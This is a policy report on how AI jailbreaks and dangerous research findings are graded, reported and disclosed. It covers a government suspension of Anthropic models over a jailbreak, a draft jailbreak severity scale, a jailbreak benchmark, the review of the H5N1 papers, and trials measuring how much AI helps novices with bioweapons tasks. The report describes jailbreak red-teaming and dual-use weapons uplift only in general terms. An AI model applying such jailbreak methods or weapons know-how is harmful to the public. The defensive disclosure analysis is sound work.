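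Accounts of what happened the next day conflict. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., cited a national security threat without explaining it, and gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards that was available to selected partners.

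Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. The order barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. US export rules can treat giving a foreign national access to a technology as an export, even inside the country. Anthropic said that the letter did not specify the danger and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak. Users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

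Anthropic had shown Amazon's report to Moussouris, who told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. She said that the researchers had asked for the kind of help that people defending software normally need. A source familiar with the government's thinking replied that the suspension would never have happened if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing it as isolated. Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is still the strongest evidence in this dispute.

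The government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department had issued the order, wrote on X that officials had worked with Anthropic for two weeks "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to the news site CyberScoop.

The jailbreak may not have been the only cause of the order. Anthropic and the administration had already fallen out over military use of the company's models, and Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that the National Security Agency was pressing for export controls before Fable 5 came out. Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher they interviewed, thought the order was on "very shaky legal ground". Another finder's report might therefore cause much less alarm. But there is no sign that Amazon controlled what happened after Jassy's call, even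 though it was one of Anthropic's largest investors, with at least $13 billion in the company, and a lone researcher would have even less influence.

Since then, Anthropic has promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks, so if someone reports one privately to the company, officials may hear of it too.

### Grading a jailbreak

After restoring access, Anthropic published a draft scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity, which it was developing with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It runs from CJS-0, which is merely informational, to CJS-4, which is critical, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores the jailbreak on four questions and adds up the scores:

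- **Capability gain:** how far does it take an attacker beyond the tools already available?
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or tasks does it work on?
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill does it take to turn the technique into an attack?
- **Discoverability:** how easily can an attacker get hold of the technique?

If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops at CJS-0. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell before anyone else knew of it would have been serious, but one that produces the same answer today scores zero because every security scanner can detect the flaw.

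According to Anthropic, weaker models could do everything that Amazon's jailbreak got Fable 5 to do, so the jailbreak would presumably also be CJS-0. Readers may distrust a scale that clears Anthropic, its main author, though Amazon, which reported the jailbreak, helped draft it. The scale would at least have narrowed the argument, because officials and Anthropic could have run the same task on other models and compared the results instead of arguing about whether a "jailbreak" was dangerous.

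On the discoverability score, a technique that is already public gets full marks, while one that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, gets zero. Publishing a jailbreak therefore raises its official severity, and a researcher who keeps quiet may see the company treat her report as less urgent. Scoring a confidential technique at zero also assumes that nobody else has found it. Anthropic gives full marks to a technique so easy to find that it might as well be public, but an assessor has to guess how easily others could find it.

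The total sets a minimum level, which assessors can raise, for instance if no fix is likely soon. The draft covers only cyberattacks, so it does not apply to a jailbreak that yields biological instructions.

CNAS proposes that the government grade jailbreaks. The National Security Agency and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body in the Commerce Department, would reproduce each reported jailbreak, try it on other companies' models and assess the risk. They would also consider whether it works only for a single question or throughout a long task by an AI agent. Government grading would remove the company's conflict of interest, but the same agencies would authorise public disclosure, so someone who finds a jailbreak might need their permission to publish it.

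### Proposals for reporting and publication

Other proposals try to protect researchers or get their reports to the right people. Longpre and Appel summarise a 2025 paper with 34 authors that recommends a standard flaw report, legal protection for good-faith testers and a Disclosure Coordination Center. The centre would pass each report to every affected company and, after a delay, to the public. It would set the delay for sensitive flaws and handle companies' requests for more time. A company can also end a researcher's work by banning their account, without going to court, and Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI’s Flaws* (2025) adds that the protection should cover such bans as well as lawsuits.

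HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties for other firms, launched a voluntary safe harbour for AI research in January 2026. Companies that adopt it promise not to sue good-faith researchers, to exempt them from some restrictive terms of service, and to support them if someone else makes a claim over authorised work (SiliconANGLE, *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor*, 2026). Since 2022, the US Justice Department has had a policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law. HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, says this policy doesn't necessarily cover all AI research (CyberScoop, *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*).

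The new safe harbour applies only to systems that the adopting company owns or controls. A researcher checking whether a jailbreak works on four companies' models would need all four to adopt it to be covered for every test. The safe harbour also protects testing more clearly than it protects publication.

FLARE-AI, an open-source tool released in July 2026, produces a single flaw report for all the recipients the finder chooses. It has six required questions and up to 30 optional ones. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, surveyed 12 existing reporting systems and found that they require different information and follow different rules. Reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more. At its release, FLARE-AI was a demonstration that could deliver reports to only a few organisations.

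Barton-Cooper and Gleave proposed a fuller clearinghouse in August 2026. An independent organisation would grade each jailbreak against a common standard, notify all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at once, and set a limited embargo. Afterwards it would help the finder publish with credit, pay her from a fund that developers contribute to, and release statistics on how long each company took to fix its models. Until the clearinghouse exists, they want companies to narrow their nondisclosure agreements and allow participants to inform governments and other affected developers.

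| Proposal | What the finder could publish | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination centre (Longpre and Appel) | The flaw, after a delay set by the centre | No detailed rule for prompts that stay dangerous |
| HackerOne's safe harbour | Whatever she and the company agree | Companies choose whether to adopt it |
| FLARE-AI | No new right to publish | Few recipients so far |
| Clearinghouse (Barton-Cooper and Gleave) | A general account, after a fix or a set period, without full prompts or harmful answers | Developers have to cooperate and help pay for it |

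The clearinghouse suits jailbreaks best because it does not depend on a complete fix. When the embargo ends, the public learns that the jailbreak existed, how serious it was and how the company responded, while the prompt stays confidential in case a variant still works. Scientists cannot check a result from a general account, so they would still need another way to see the evidence.

### Publishing results without the prompts

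*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, published in October 2026, shows how much a researcher can disclose without releasing a working prompt. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested eight open-weight models for MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks. They gave the models 264 harmful requests in 11 categories, first directly and then disguised with known jailbreak techniques. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, and they call this difference of 7.57 percentage points the resilience gap.

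They published each model's overall grade and gap, and described their scoring rules and evaluator's error rates. They published only averages across all eight models for categories of harm and types of attack. They withheld the prompts, the code and the names of specific techniques, partly to avoid helping attackers and partly because developers could use them to train a model to pass the test without making it safer. Auditors and trusted researchers can apply to examine the complete records under controlled conditions.

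Maple and colleagues treated each release as irreversible and judged it by its worst realistic harm. They expect never to publish model-by-model results for weapons capable of mass harm, because an attacker could use those results to find the most useful model. Child-safety experts told them that model-by-model results on child sexual exploitation would help the organisations that respond to it. They plan to publish those results once they can give reliable margins of error. They could not do so this time because their automated evaluator still made too many mistakes.

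From the averages, a hospital choosing between two of the models can see which one is more resilient overall, but not which is more likely to help with a weapon. The gap can also mislead, since three of the larger models gave *fewer* unsafe answers when under attack, which may mean that they were robust or that they failed to understand the disguised requests. And because the benchmark uses known techniques and only one message at a time, a good grade is weak evidence that a model would resist a determined attacker who invents a new technique or continues the conversation.

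Someone who finds a single jailbreak can use much of this format. She could name the model and version, describe the general kind of harm, and report how often the technique worked and how often the model misbehaved without it. Unlike MLCommons, she may have discovered something new, so she should give the developer time to respond before she publishes.

### When the company does not answer

A developer may not respond to a report simply because it went to the wrong inbox. Barton-Cooper and Gleave often had to contact people they knew on the relevant teams before anyone paid attention, which most researchers cannot do. Developers may also have a legal motive for not responding. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite scholars who warned in 2024 that a developer might avoid documenting its models' risks because the record could later help someone sue it for negligence.

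The finder should keep a dated record of her attempts. The standard report that Longpre and Appel recommend is a useful template because it covers the system tested, the times, the steps to reproduce the flaw and how often it appears. The record should contain no more dangerous output than she needs to show the problem is real, and she should redact whatever she sends to a general address.

If a second message also gets no reply, she can go to a third party. FLARE-AI can prepare a report for CERT/CC and for other developers whose models may be affected. She should do this before joining a confidential bounty, because the agreement may prevent her from telling anyone else. She can also inform a government testing body. The Fable 5 case suggests including a comparison with weaker models and other available tools, so officials can see what the jailbreak adds.

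If these routes fail, she can say publicly that the model has an unfixed jailbreak and that the company has not responded, without revealing the method. Barton-Cooper did this in August 2026, ten months after his unanswered email to xAI. He and Gleave named the company but did not describe the prompt or the answer. Such a statement puts some pressure on the company and warns its customers, but attackers also learn from it that the model is worth trying.

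Releasing the prompt as well would put more pressure on the company, but the risk is very hard to justify for a universal jailbreak that produces weapons instructions while the model is still vulnerable. Releasing the prompt is easier to defend if the jailbreak unlocks only what weaker models already provide.

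## How the life sciences review dangerous research before publication

Someone who finds a jailbreak often decides alone what to publish, but a biologist who wants to make a virus more dangerous normally needs a funder, an employer, a secure laboratory and eventually a journal. Any of these can ask questions or refuse, so reviewers can intervene before there is a dangerous result to disclose.

### What reviewers look for

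Dual-use research of concern is legitimate life-science research whose results others could readily misuse to cause serious harm. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts, advises the US government on such research. In 2007 the board defined the term as research that one can reasonably expect to yield knowledge, products or technologies that others could "directly" misapply to threaten public health, agriculture or the environment. The word "directly" narrows the definition, because much of biology could eventually help someone do harm.

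Review begins with a trigger, a rule that picks out the projects needing a closer look. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) describes the trigger the US government adopted in 2012. It combined a list of 15 pathogens and toxins with a list of seven experimental effects, such as making an agent more harmful or more transmissible. If a project involved an agent and an effect on these lists, reviewers asked whether it met the definition of dual-use research of concern. If it did, they weighed its risks and benefits and examined a plan for reducing the risks. The funder could then fund the project, require changes or refuse funding.

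A list of pathogens is easy to apply, but it doesn't cover a mild organism that an experiment would make dangerous. In 2016 the NSABB proposed judging experiments by the pathogen they would be expected to produce, and the government adopted this approach in 2017 for research that might create a pandemic pathogen. Some scientists objected that nobody can know the result of an experiment in advance. Epstein answers that a rule meant to prevent dangerous experiments has to rely on predictions, because waiting for the result would mean doing the experiment first.

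Under the 2017 rules, reviewers from outside the agency offering the money considered questions such as these:

- Could this pathogen credibly cause a pandemic in the future?
- Is there a safer way to answer the same scientific question?
- Do the potential benefits justify the potential risks?
- Can the institution cope with an accident or a security breach?
- Will the researchers communicate the results responsibly?

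Epstein calls the requirement behind the first question the "No Blue Sky" principle. If a pathogen would almost certainly never arise without the experiment, studying how to fight it protects people only from the research itself. The last question replaced the 2013 rules' expectation that researchers would share their results broadly.

Few projects reached these reviewers. In seven years the US health department examined four. It approved two with changes, funded a third without its most dangerous part and turned down the fourth. Yet in a survey of biosafety professionals, 63 of 361 said their institutions did work that might create such pathogens. Either many of them misunderstood the category or most of this work went unreviewed, and Epstein finds neither explanation reassuring.

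### Before the experiment or after it

| | Reviewing a proposal | Reviewing a finished manuscript |
|---|---|---|
| What already exists | A plan | The result, perhaps the organism, and several people who know how they made it |
| Who has leverage | The funder and the institution | Journal editors, and governments with secrecy or export laws |
| What they can do | Refuse, change the experiment, require a safer method, agree in advance how to report results | Publish, ask for revisions, remove details, delay, reject |
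| Main weakness | Nobody knows the result yet | A rejected author can publish elsewhere |

Blocking a manuscript is also much harder on the scientist than turning down a proposal. She can lose years of work and the credit for it, rather than just a plan, so she has good reason to fight the decision. Reviewers are under pressure too, because by then rivals may be about to publish and journalists may have heard of the result.

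Early review cannot replace late review. The scientists who modified mousepox in 2001 had not expected their virus to kill vaccinated mice, so a committee reading their proposal would probably have approved it. The sensible arrangement is to review the plan and require researchers to stop and report if the work becomes dangerous. The NSABB proposed a similar oversight system in 2007, but according to *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*, it was still waiting for an official response in late 2011, when it received two finished manuscripts.

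### The H5N1 papers

H5N1 is a strain of bird flu that rarely infects people and does not spread easily among them. In September 2011, Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands told a conference in Malta that his team had made a version that could spread through the air between ferrets, the animals scientists most often use to study how flu might spread in humans. *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* quotes him calling it "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin-Madison had done similar work with less virulent strains. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both groups. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

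Researchers disagreed about how deadly a version that spread between people would be. Of 577 people with laboratory-confirmed infections by January 2012, 340 had died, or 59%. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* describes the dispute over this figure. The virologist Peter Palese thought it was too high because it left out people with mild infections who never went to hospital. Osterholm and Kelley replied that blood surveys supported a rate between 30% and 80%. Even a virus with a far lower death rate could cause a catastrophe if it spread as easily as ordinary flu.

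#### The advice to redact

In December 2011 the NSABB recommended that the journals publish the papers only if they left out the details needed to repeat the experiments. The vote was unanimous, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*. The board wanted the world to know that H5N1 could acquire the ability to spread between mammals, which had been uncertain until then. It also wanted the missing details to go to health officials and researchers with a legitimate need for them.

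The board had no legal power over either journal, but NIH agreed with its recommendation and both journals held back the papers, as CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* reports. There was no precedent for withholding the results of a publicly funded project after submission, according to *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens*. In January, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues agreed to pause such experiments for 60 days while the debate went on, but the pause lasted a year.

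The case for redaction was that a paper could warn of a possible pandemic without giving the methods for making the virus. Governments could prepare once they knew a pandemic was possible, and very few people needed to make the virus themselves. If someone misused the methods, or had an accident while repeating the work, the outbreak would not stay in one country.

Opponents doubted both the danger and the plan to limit access to approved recipients. One scientist, quoted by Zimmer in *Should the new flu stay secret or does secrecy kill*, argued that nobody could conclude from ferrets that the virus would spread among humans. In this scientist's view, the paper was unlike plans for a nuclear weapon because it only enabled further experiments, and science papers are published so that others can repeat the work. The scientist added that the best experiments often come from unknown researchers,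 who would be unlikely to be on an approved list.

#### Why restricted sharing failed

The plan to redact required a way to get the details to the people who needed them, and nobody had one. Someone would have had to decide which laboratories qualified, check who worked there, send them the material securely and deal with leaks. The people with the strongest claim included health officials in countries where H5N1 was circulating, so a list drawn up by the United States would also have been a diplomatic problem. US government policy was another obstacle, because since 1985 it had left basic research unrestricted unless it was classified, and a classified paper could hardly be sent to flu laboratories around the world.

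After a World Health Organization meeting in Geneva in February 2012, 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries called for full publication. *One Study, Two Paths* quotes a board member, Ken Berns, as saying that the board found it "couldn't make redaction work". There was no good international mechanism for passing on the details, and no agency was willing to take on the job.

#### The second vote

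The board met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised manuscripts, unpublished data and a classified briefing. It voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. It voted 12 to 6 to recommend communicating the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after further revision.

NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the reasoning on both sides. The majority thought the revised papers would not enable misuse in the near term, because the viruses they described did not appear to be both highly lethal and transmissible through the air. The results might help officials spot worrying changes in wild viruses and choose strains for vaccine stockpiles. Redaction might also lead other countries to stop sharing information if the United States seemed to be keeping useful findings to itself.

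The six dissenters thought, from Fouchier's data, that his modified viruses did appear to be as harmful as the original strain, so the paper would immediately enable misuse. They also considered the benefits remote. Wild viruses might evolve along another path, and officials who concentrated on the laboratory changes could miss the ones that mattered. Existing surveillance also could not detect a highly transmissible virus before it had spread.

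The dissenters' argument about surveillance is strong, because a warning is of little use if nobody can act on it. But the main disagreement was about what the paper showed, and 18 people who had read it and questioned its author still split 12 to 6. An outsider reading a redacted version could not have judged which side was right.

The board reversed its advice after the manuscripts had changed, it had received new evidence, and the option it originally preferred had turned out not to exist, so the reversal doesn't prove that the first advice was mistaken. Even the majority wanted Fouchier to leave out any further information that would help someone build a virus that was both lethal and airborne. It urged the government to set up a secure way of sharing sensitive results, because it expected findings "in the very near future" that nobody should publish widely.

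#### The Dutch export licence

*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper online on 2 May 2012. The Dutch government held that Fouchier needed an export licence to send his manuscript to an American journal, because European Union law controls the export of knowledge about producing certain pathogens as well as the pathogens themselves. Fouchier thought this an unacceptable restriction on science, but he applied for a licence and received it in late April. *Science* published his paper in June.

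Erasmus Medical Center later challenged the licence requirement. EU export law exempts basic scientific research, but in 2013 a Dutch court ruled that the exemption did not cover this work. An appeal court set the judgment aside in 2015 without deciding whether the exemption applied. The requirement gave the Dutch government a power that the American board never had, because Fouchier would have risked prosecution by submitting the paper without a licence. The government could use that power only because the journal was abroad.

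Nobody is known to have misused either paper. This is weak evidence about whether publishing them was wise, because if the risk was one in 1,000, there would most likely be no known misuse either.

### A withheld sequence and a public warning

In 2013, scientists at California's public health department reported finding a supposedly new botulinum toxin in a sick infant. They withheld its genetic sequence because existing antitoxins seemed not to work against it. The NSABB had first wanted the same kind of redaction for H5N1, but the botulinum case seemed easier because one laboratory held the samples and the sequence was a well-defined piece of information to leave out.

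The toxin turned out to be a hybrid of two known types, A and F, and antitoxin against type A neutralised it. Secrecy delayed this correction, but the researchers could have shortened the delay by quickly sending samples and data to two or three independent laboratories while withholding the sequence from the public. Anyone who keeps a finding secret because of one alarming measurement should get someone else to repeat that measurement first.

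In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* against creating mirror bacteria. Many of the molecules in living things have a left-handed and a right-handed form, and life on Earth uses only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. The scientists thought it might evade the immune defences of people, animals and plants and have few natural predators. Some of them had worked towards creating mirror cells themselves. They had no measurements for others to repeat, because nobody could yet make a mirror bacterium, and they thought it would take at least a decade. They recommended that nobody try unless strong evidence emerged that it would be safe.

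The scientists who warned about mirror organisms could have told only a few governments, in confidence. Instead they published an article in one of the world's most widely read journals, with a technical report of about 300 pages. This created an attention hazard, because a hostile state that had never considered mirror organisms might now take an interest.

The case for going public was still good. Someone who finds a software flaw can privately tell the one company able to fix it, but the people who could create mirror life by accident or out of curiosity were scattered across many laboratories and countries. They could not avoid a danger they had not heard of. Funders also needed a reason to turn down projects that looked harmless. Attackers had no finished method to steal, and the long lead time gave critics a chance to find errors before anyone had to act. An attacker would have learned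 much more from a warning ten years later, when several laboratories were close to success.

The warning has already influenced policy in the United States, which now refuses federal funding for creating mirror organisms. Scientists remain divided over a ban, according to Huxiu's Chinese-language report on the new US rules (2026). Mirror bacteria are an unusually clear case under the "No Blue Sky" principle, since they would almost certainly never arise unless somebody built them.

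### The US rules in December 2026

In May 2024 the White House merged the older rules into a single policy on dual-use research and on pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential. Epstein notes that the new policy still required the benefits to justify the risks but dropped the "No Blue Sky" principle. NIH was to start applying it on 6 May 2025. On 5 May President Trump signed an executive order calling for a replacement, and two days later NIH withdrew its instructions for the 2024 policy in its *Implementation Update*. NIH also stopped accepting applications for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that gives a biological agent new and more harmful properties. In June 2025 it began suspending or ending its support for existing projects involving such research.

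*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaced the earlier policy on 20 July 2026. The government now refuses to fund the most dangerous work instead of reviewing it. The policy lists seven outcomes, including making an agent more harmful, more transmissible or resistant to treatment, and recreating an extinct one. Research counts as dangerous gain-of-function if it seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of these outcomes and could have significant negative consequences for society. The policy no longer includes a list of pathogens. It explicitly counts an information hazard as a possible consequence, so a reviewer may object to what a project would teach people even if the laboratory is perfectly safe.

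Work that only *might* lead to one of the seven outcomes can still get funding, after these steps:

1. The lead researcher states in writing whether the project could fall into either category.
2. If it might, she and a committee of at least five experts at her institution analyse the risks and benefits.
3. If an agency is considering paying for it, they add a full assessment and a plan for reducing the risks.
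4. A single national board, independent of the project, makes a recommendation to the agency, normally within 90 days.
5. If the agency funds the project, the institution's committee checks it at least once a year.

If the work unexpectedly turns into dangerous gain-of-function research, the researcher must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. If she doesn't, she and her institution can lose their current grants and be barred from federal life-science funding for up to five years. The national board may audit up to a quarter of researchers' declarations that a project raises no concern. These audits address the weakness Epstein found in the earlier rules, which depended on somebody flagging the project.

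The policy is much weaker on publication. A plan for reducing risk can include warning a journal before submitting a manuscript, and authors must describe their precautions if the journal asks. Editors "could consider" stricter review but are not required to. A surprising result from an approved project could therefore put a journal in much the same position as in 2011.

The new system is not fully working yet. Agencies had 120 days, until 17 November, to issue detailed guidance. In late November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes for its researchers, still described NIH's own requirements as pending and the research NIH had flagged earlier as paused. Huxiu reports 40 paused projects, about half of them related to tuberculosis. Institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their committees.

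The policy's critics include people who wanted stricter rules. Huxiu reports that Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long argued for tighter control, thinks the wording is so uncertain that the policy could turn out too loose or too strict. His concern is justified, because the policy prohibits dangerous gain-of-function research outright, but a footnote to the definition calls for weighing the benefits of work on vaccines and treatments against the harm, and it's unclear how benefits could justify a project in a prohibited category. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, sees the policy as an attempt to chill all research on infectious disease. The American Society for Microbiology warned in a public statement, quoted in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, that shutting down the policy's broad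 categories of research would leave the country less able to respond to outbreaks.

The ban also applies only to federal funding. A private company that takes none is "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures, but requiring it to do so would take new regulations or an act of Congress. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the same gap in the rules for buying synthetic DNA.

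### Germany's approach

Germany relies more on researchers to regulate themselves. In 2014 its main research funder, the DFG, and its national academy of sciences, the Leopoldina, issued recommendations on research that others could misuse. They then set up a joint committee to help universities and institutes create local ethics committees, which advise scientists on whether and how to carry out and publish such work. Earlier in 2014, the German Ethics Council, which advises the government and parliament, had called for a law requiring researchers to consult a national commission.

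| | US policy of July 2026 | German ethics committees | EU export control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches | Institutions that take federal life-science money | Scientists in any field who seek advice | Anyone sending listed technology out of the EU |
| Decides | Funding agency, after national review | Mostly the scientist and her institution | National government |
| Main sanction | Loss of funding | None of its own | Prosecution |

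The German committees can consider projects in any field, including computer science, and a scientist can consult one without fearing that its answer will end her grant. But someone determined to publish can ignore the advice. The American policy is much harder to ignore, which gives researchers a motive to describe their work as harmless. A German scientist who wants to send a sensitive manuscript abroad must also comply with export law, regardless of how the work was funded.

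### What carries over to AI

Very little AI research falls under the US policy. Purely computational work is not prohibited, even if it designs new biological agents, unless it involves a country, institution or person that the government considers a concern. The policy applies once a proposal includes plans to make the agent. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) explains that the White House will convene a group to monitor other AI work in biology rather than deny it funding.

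The rules work in the life sciences because institutions have leverage over researchers, and extending the rules to AI would not reproduce that leverage. The H5N1 researchers needed government grants, high-containment laboratories and permission to handle a regulated virus, and they wanted papers in prestigious journals. A person who finds a jailbreak may need only an account and some spare time, and can post it online the same day. She has no grant for a funder to withdraw, and if the model is open-weight, she does not need the developer's continued permission to use it.

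The developer is the nearest equivalent to a funder, since it controls access to its unreleased models and pays for most of the tests on them. It could require a review before an evaluation starts, but it would have a conflict of interest that biology's reviewers mostly lack. Fouchier wanted to publish, and reviewers considered whether he should hold something back. A company with an embarrassing test result may prefer to publish nothing, so its reviewers would also need the power to require disclosure. The 2017 rules put the decision above the agency that wanted to fund the research, and by the same logic somebody outside the company should have a say.

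Biology's trigger for review would also work badly for AI. Experiments that make a pathogen more dangerous are a small part of biology, but AI evaluation teams test for dangerous capabilities every day. If every such test needed approval from a national board, safety work would slow down while model development continued. It would be better to base the trigger on the kind of output a test is likely to produce. A multiple-choice virology exam needs little scrutiny, but a study that will generate detailed instructions, or have people carry them out in a laboratory, should be reviewed beforehand.

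AI and the life sciences also differ in speed. Nine months passed between Fouchier's talk in Malta and the publication of his paper, and the new US board will normally have 90 days to review each proposal. Software security teams are already abandoning 90-day deadlines because others find the same flaws too quickly. A hosted model may have a successor before a slow committee reports.

The most useful practice for AI developers and evaluators to copy is deciding what to disclose before there is a result. Before a test begins, the developer and the evaluator can agree in writing what they will publish if the model fails, which details they will withhold, and who outside the company will check an alarming number. They then negotiate without knowing the result. They should also arrange in advance how vetted specialists will receive the withheld material, because the NSABB recommended restricted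 sharing and only afterwards discovered that nobody could provide it.

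## Reporting how much AI helps with biological and chemical weapons

When a company says that its model gives little "uplift" with biological or chemical weapons, readers need to know how the company measured this. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main term because the word does not specify the design of the study, the quantity the researchers estimated or the direction of the effect. If the company explains nothing, the public has to trust its claim, but a full explanation might help an attacker.

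### Three ways of measuring uplift

The most common method is the knowledge test, or benchmark, in which a model answers written questions and evaluators usually compare its score with that of human experts. Epoch AI, a research institute, found that these tests made up about 40% of the biological evaluations in Anthropic's reports, 50% in OpenAI's and 80% in Google DeepMind's. The score is nearly useless to an attacker, but the questions and correct answers are more dangerous because together they list problems that specialists consider important and explain how to solve them.

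In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from a model by talking to it. Unlike a fixed test, this lets them follow up on promising answers. They can learn what the model will output, but they need a comparison group to measure how much more a user could do with it than without it. The transcript is the hazardous part because it may contain both a way around the safeguards and the information they are meant to block.

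A randomised trial assigns people by chance to work with or without a model, and the difference between the groups' results is the uplift. Participants write plans and notes that could be dangerous in themselves. A detailed breakdown of the results is a less obvious hazard, because if it shows that the model helped most at one particular step, an attacker learns what to ask about.

### The early studies

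In 2022 Urbina and colleagues, who used AI to look for new medicines, reversed a model that normally avoided toxic molecules. It proposed 40,000 toxic ones in six hours, a figure still in the headline of MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026), a Japanese article on AI and biological weapons. The researchers published the general approach and the number but not the molecules, so in Bostrom's terms they released an idea and withheld the data. The number was alarming, but it did not measure uplift, because nobody tested whether a person with the list could make any of them.

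Two trials followed in early 2024. In one, RAND researchers had 15 teams plan a biological attack, some with the internet alone and some with a language model as well. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two groups' plans did not differ significantly in viability (p = 0.64). If the models had made no difference, chance alone would have produced a gap at least as large as the one observed about 64% of the time.

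OpenAI's trial had 100 participants, half of them biologists with doctorates and half students. Access to GPT-4 raised average accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale for the biologists and by 0.25 points for the students. Neither gain was statistically significant. Both trials were too small to rule out a moderate effect, and both tested models now more than three years old.

### Newer tests and trials

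Until 2025, a company could cite a model's poor test scores as evidence that it knew too little to be dangerous. The Virology Capabilities Test made that much harder to argue. Its 322 questions are about fixing laboratory experiments that have gone wrong, and they leave out overtly hazardous material. OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of the expert virologists who took the test, even on questions in their own specialities. A high score does not prove that a model is dangerous, because answering questions is different from working in a laboratory.

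Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested that difference directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, the 153-participant trial described at the start of this report. For eight weeks, novices worked alone in a real laboratory on tasks that stood in for the stages of producing a virus. One group could use leading models from three companies, with the safety classifiers switched off, and the other had only the internet. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

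The result does not rule out a substantial benefit from models. People with models got further on most of the individual tasks. When the researchers pooled the data, they estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the research group's own summary, fairly claims only "some confidence there was not a large effect".

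Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found a much larger effect on work done at a computer. Across eight sets of tasks, novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Those with models also beat experts on three of the four sets where the two were compared. The study had only 57 participants, most of whom did a single task. A commentator's post, *Novice Uplift?*, puts the underlying accuracy at about 5% without models and 17% with them, a ratio nearer 3.4. By those figures, novices with models were still usually wrong, so a report that gives only the multiplier makes them sound far more competent than they were.

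*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, says the two trials together suggest that models help more with digital analysis than with laboratory work. That was probably true of models from mid-2025. But Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, warn against relying on people's lack of laboratory experience to prevent misuse, since the simplest route to it needs only foundational skills.

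Amazon and a consultancy, Nemesys Insights, ran the largest of these trials. Gupta and colleagues had 527 people with little scientific training write attack plans, which experts graded without knowing who had used a model. The researchers found "material uplift" for radiological weapons, but not for biological or chemical ones. They then retrained the model, updated its filters and repeated the test, and the model no longer crossed the threshold.

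Gupta and colleagues counted uplift as "material" only if the model improved a score significantly, and by at least a tenth of the scale, both for people who planned with it from the start and for people who used it to revise an earlier plan. In the chemical trial, the model improved the operational side of revised plans, but this did not meet the full test. A reader who saw only "no material uplift" would not know about that improvement. Gupta and colleagues published the rule as well as the verdict, so readers can disagree with the criteria they chose.

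Laboratory trials are slow. One of the researchers behind the laboratory trial reports for METR (2026) that it took a team of four more than a year and cost $1.9 million. Four new frontier models came out while it was running. Companies often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, so he proposes separate trials about twice a year to check what the quicker tests mean. He accepts that this works only if a company can tighten its safeguards after release.

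### What the transcripts added

The laboratory trial also shows that scientists can learn from material unsuitable for general publication. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reanalysed participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a study for RAND and SecureBio, an organisation that tests AI models for biological risks.

In one task, 60 people from the group with models had requested materials. According to the original analysis, 56 of them had asked for the right ones, but only 12 completed the task, which suggested that most had failed for lack of practical skill. A later review of the notebooks found that many people had asked for the right materials along with several wrong ones, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had started with materials and a method that could have worked, and 12 of those 29, or about 41%, succeeded.

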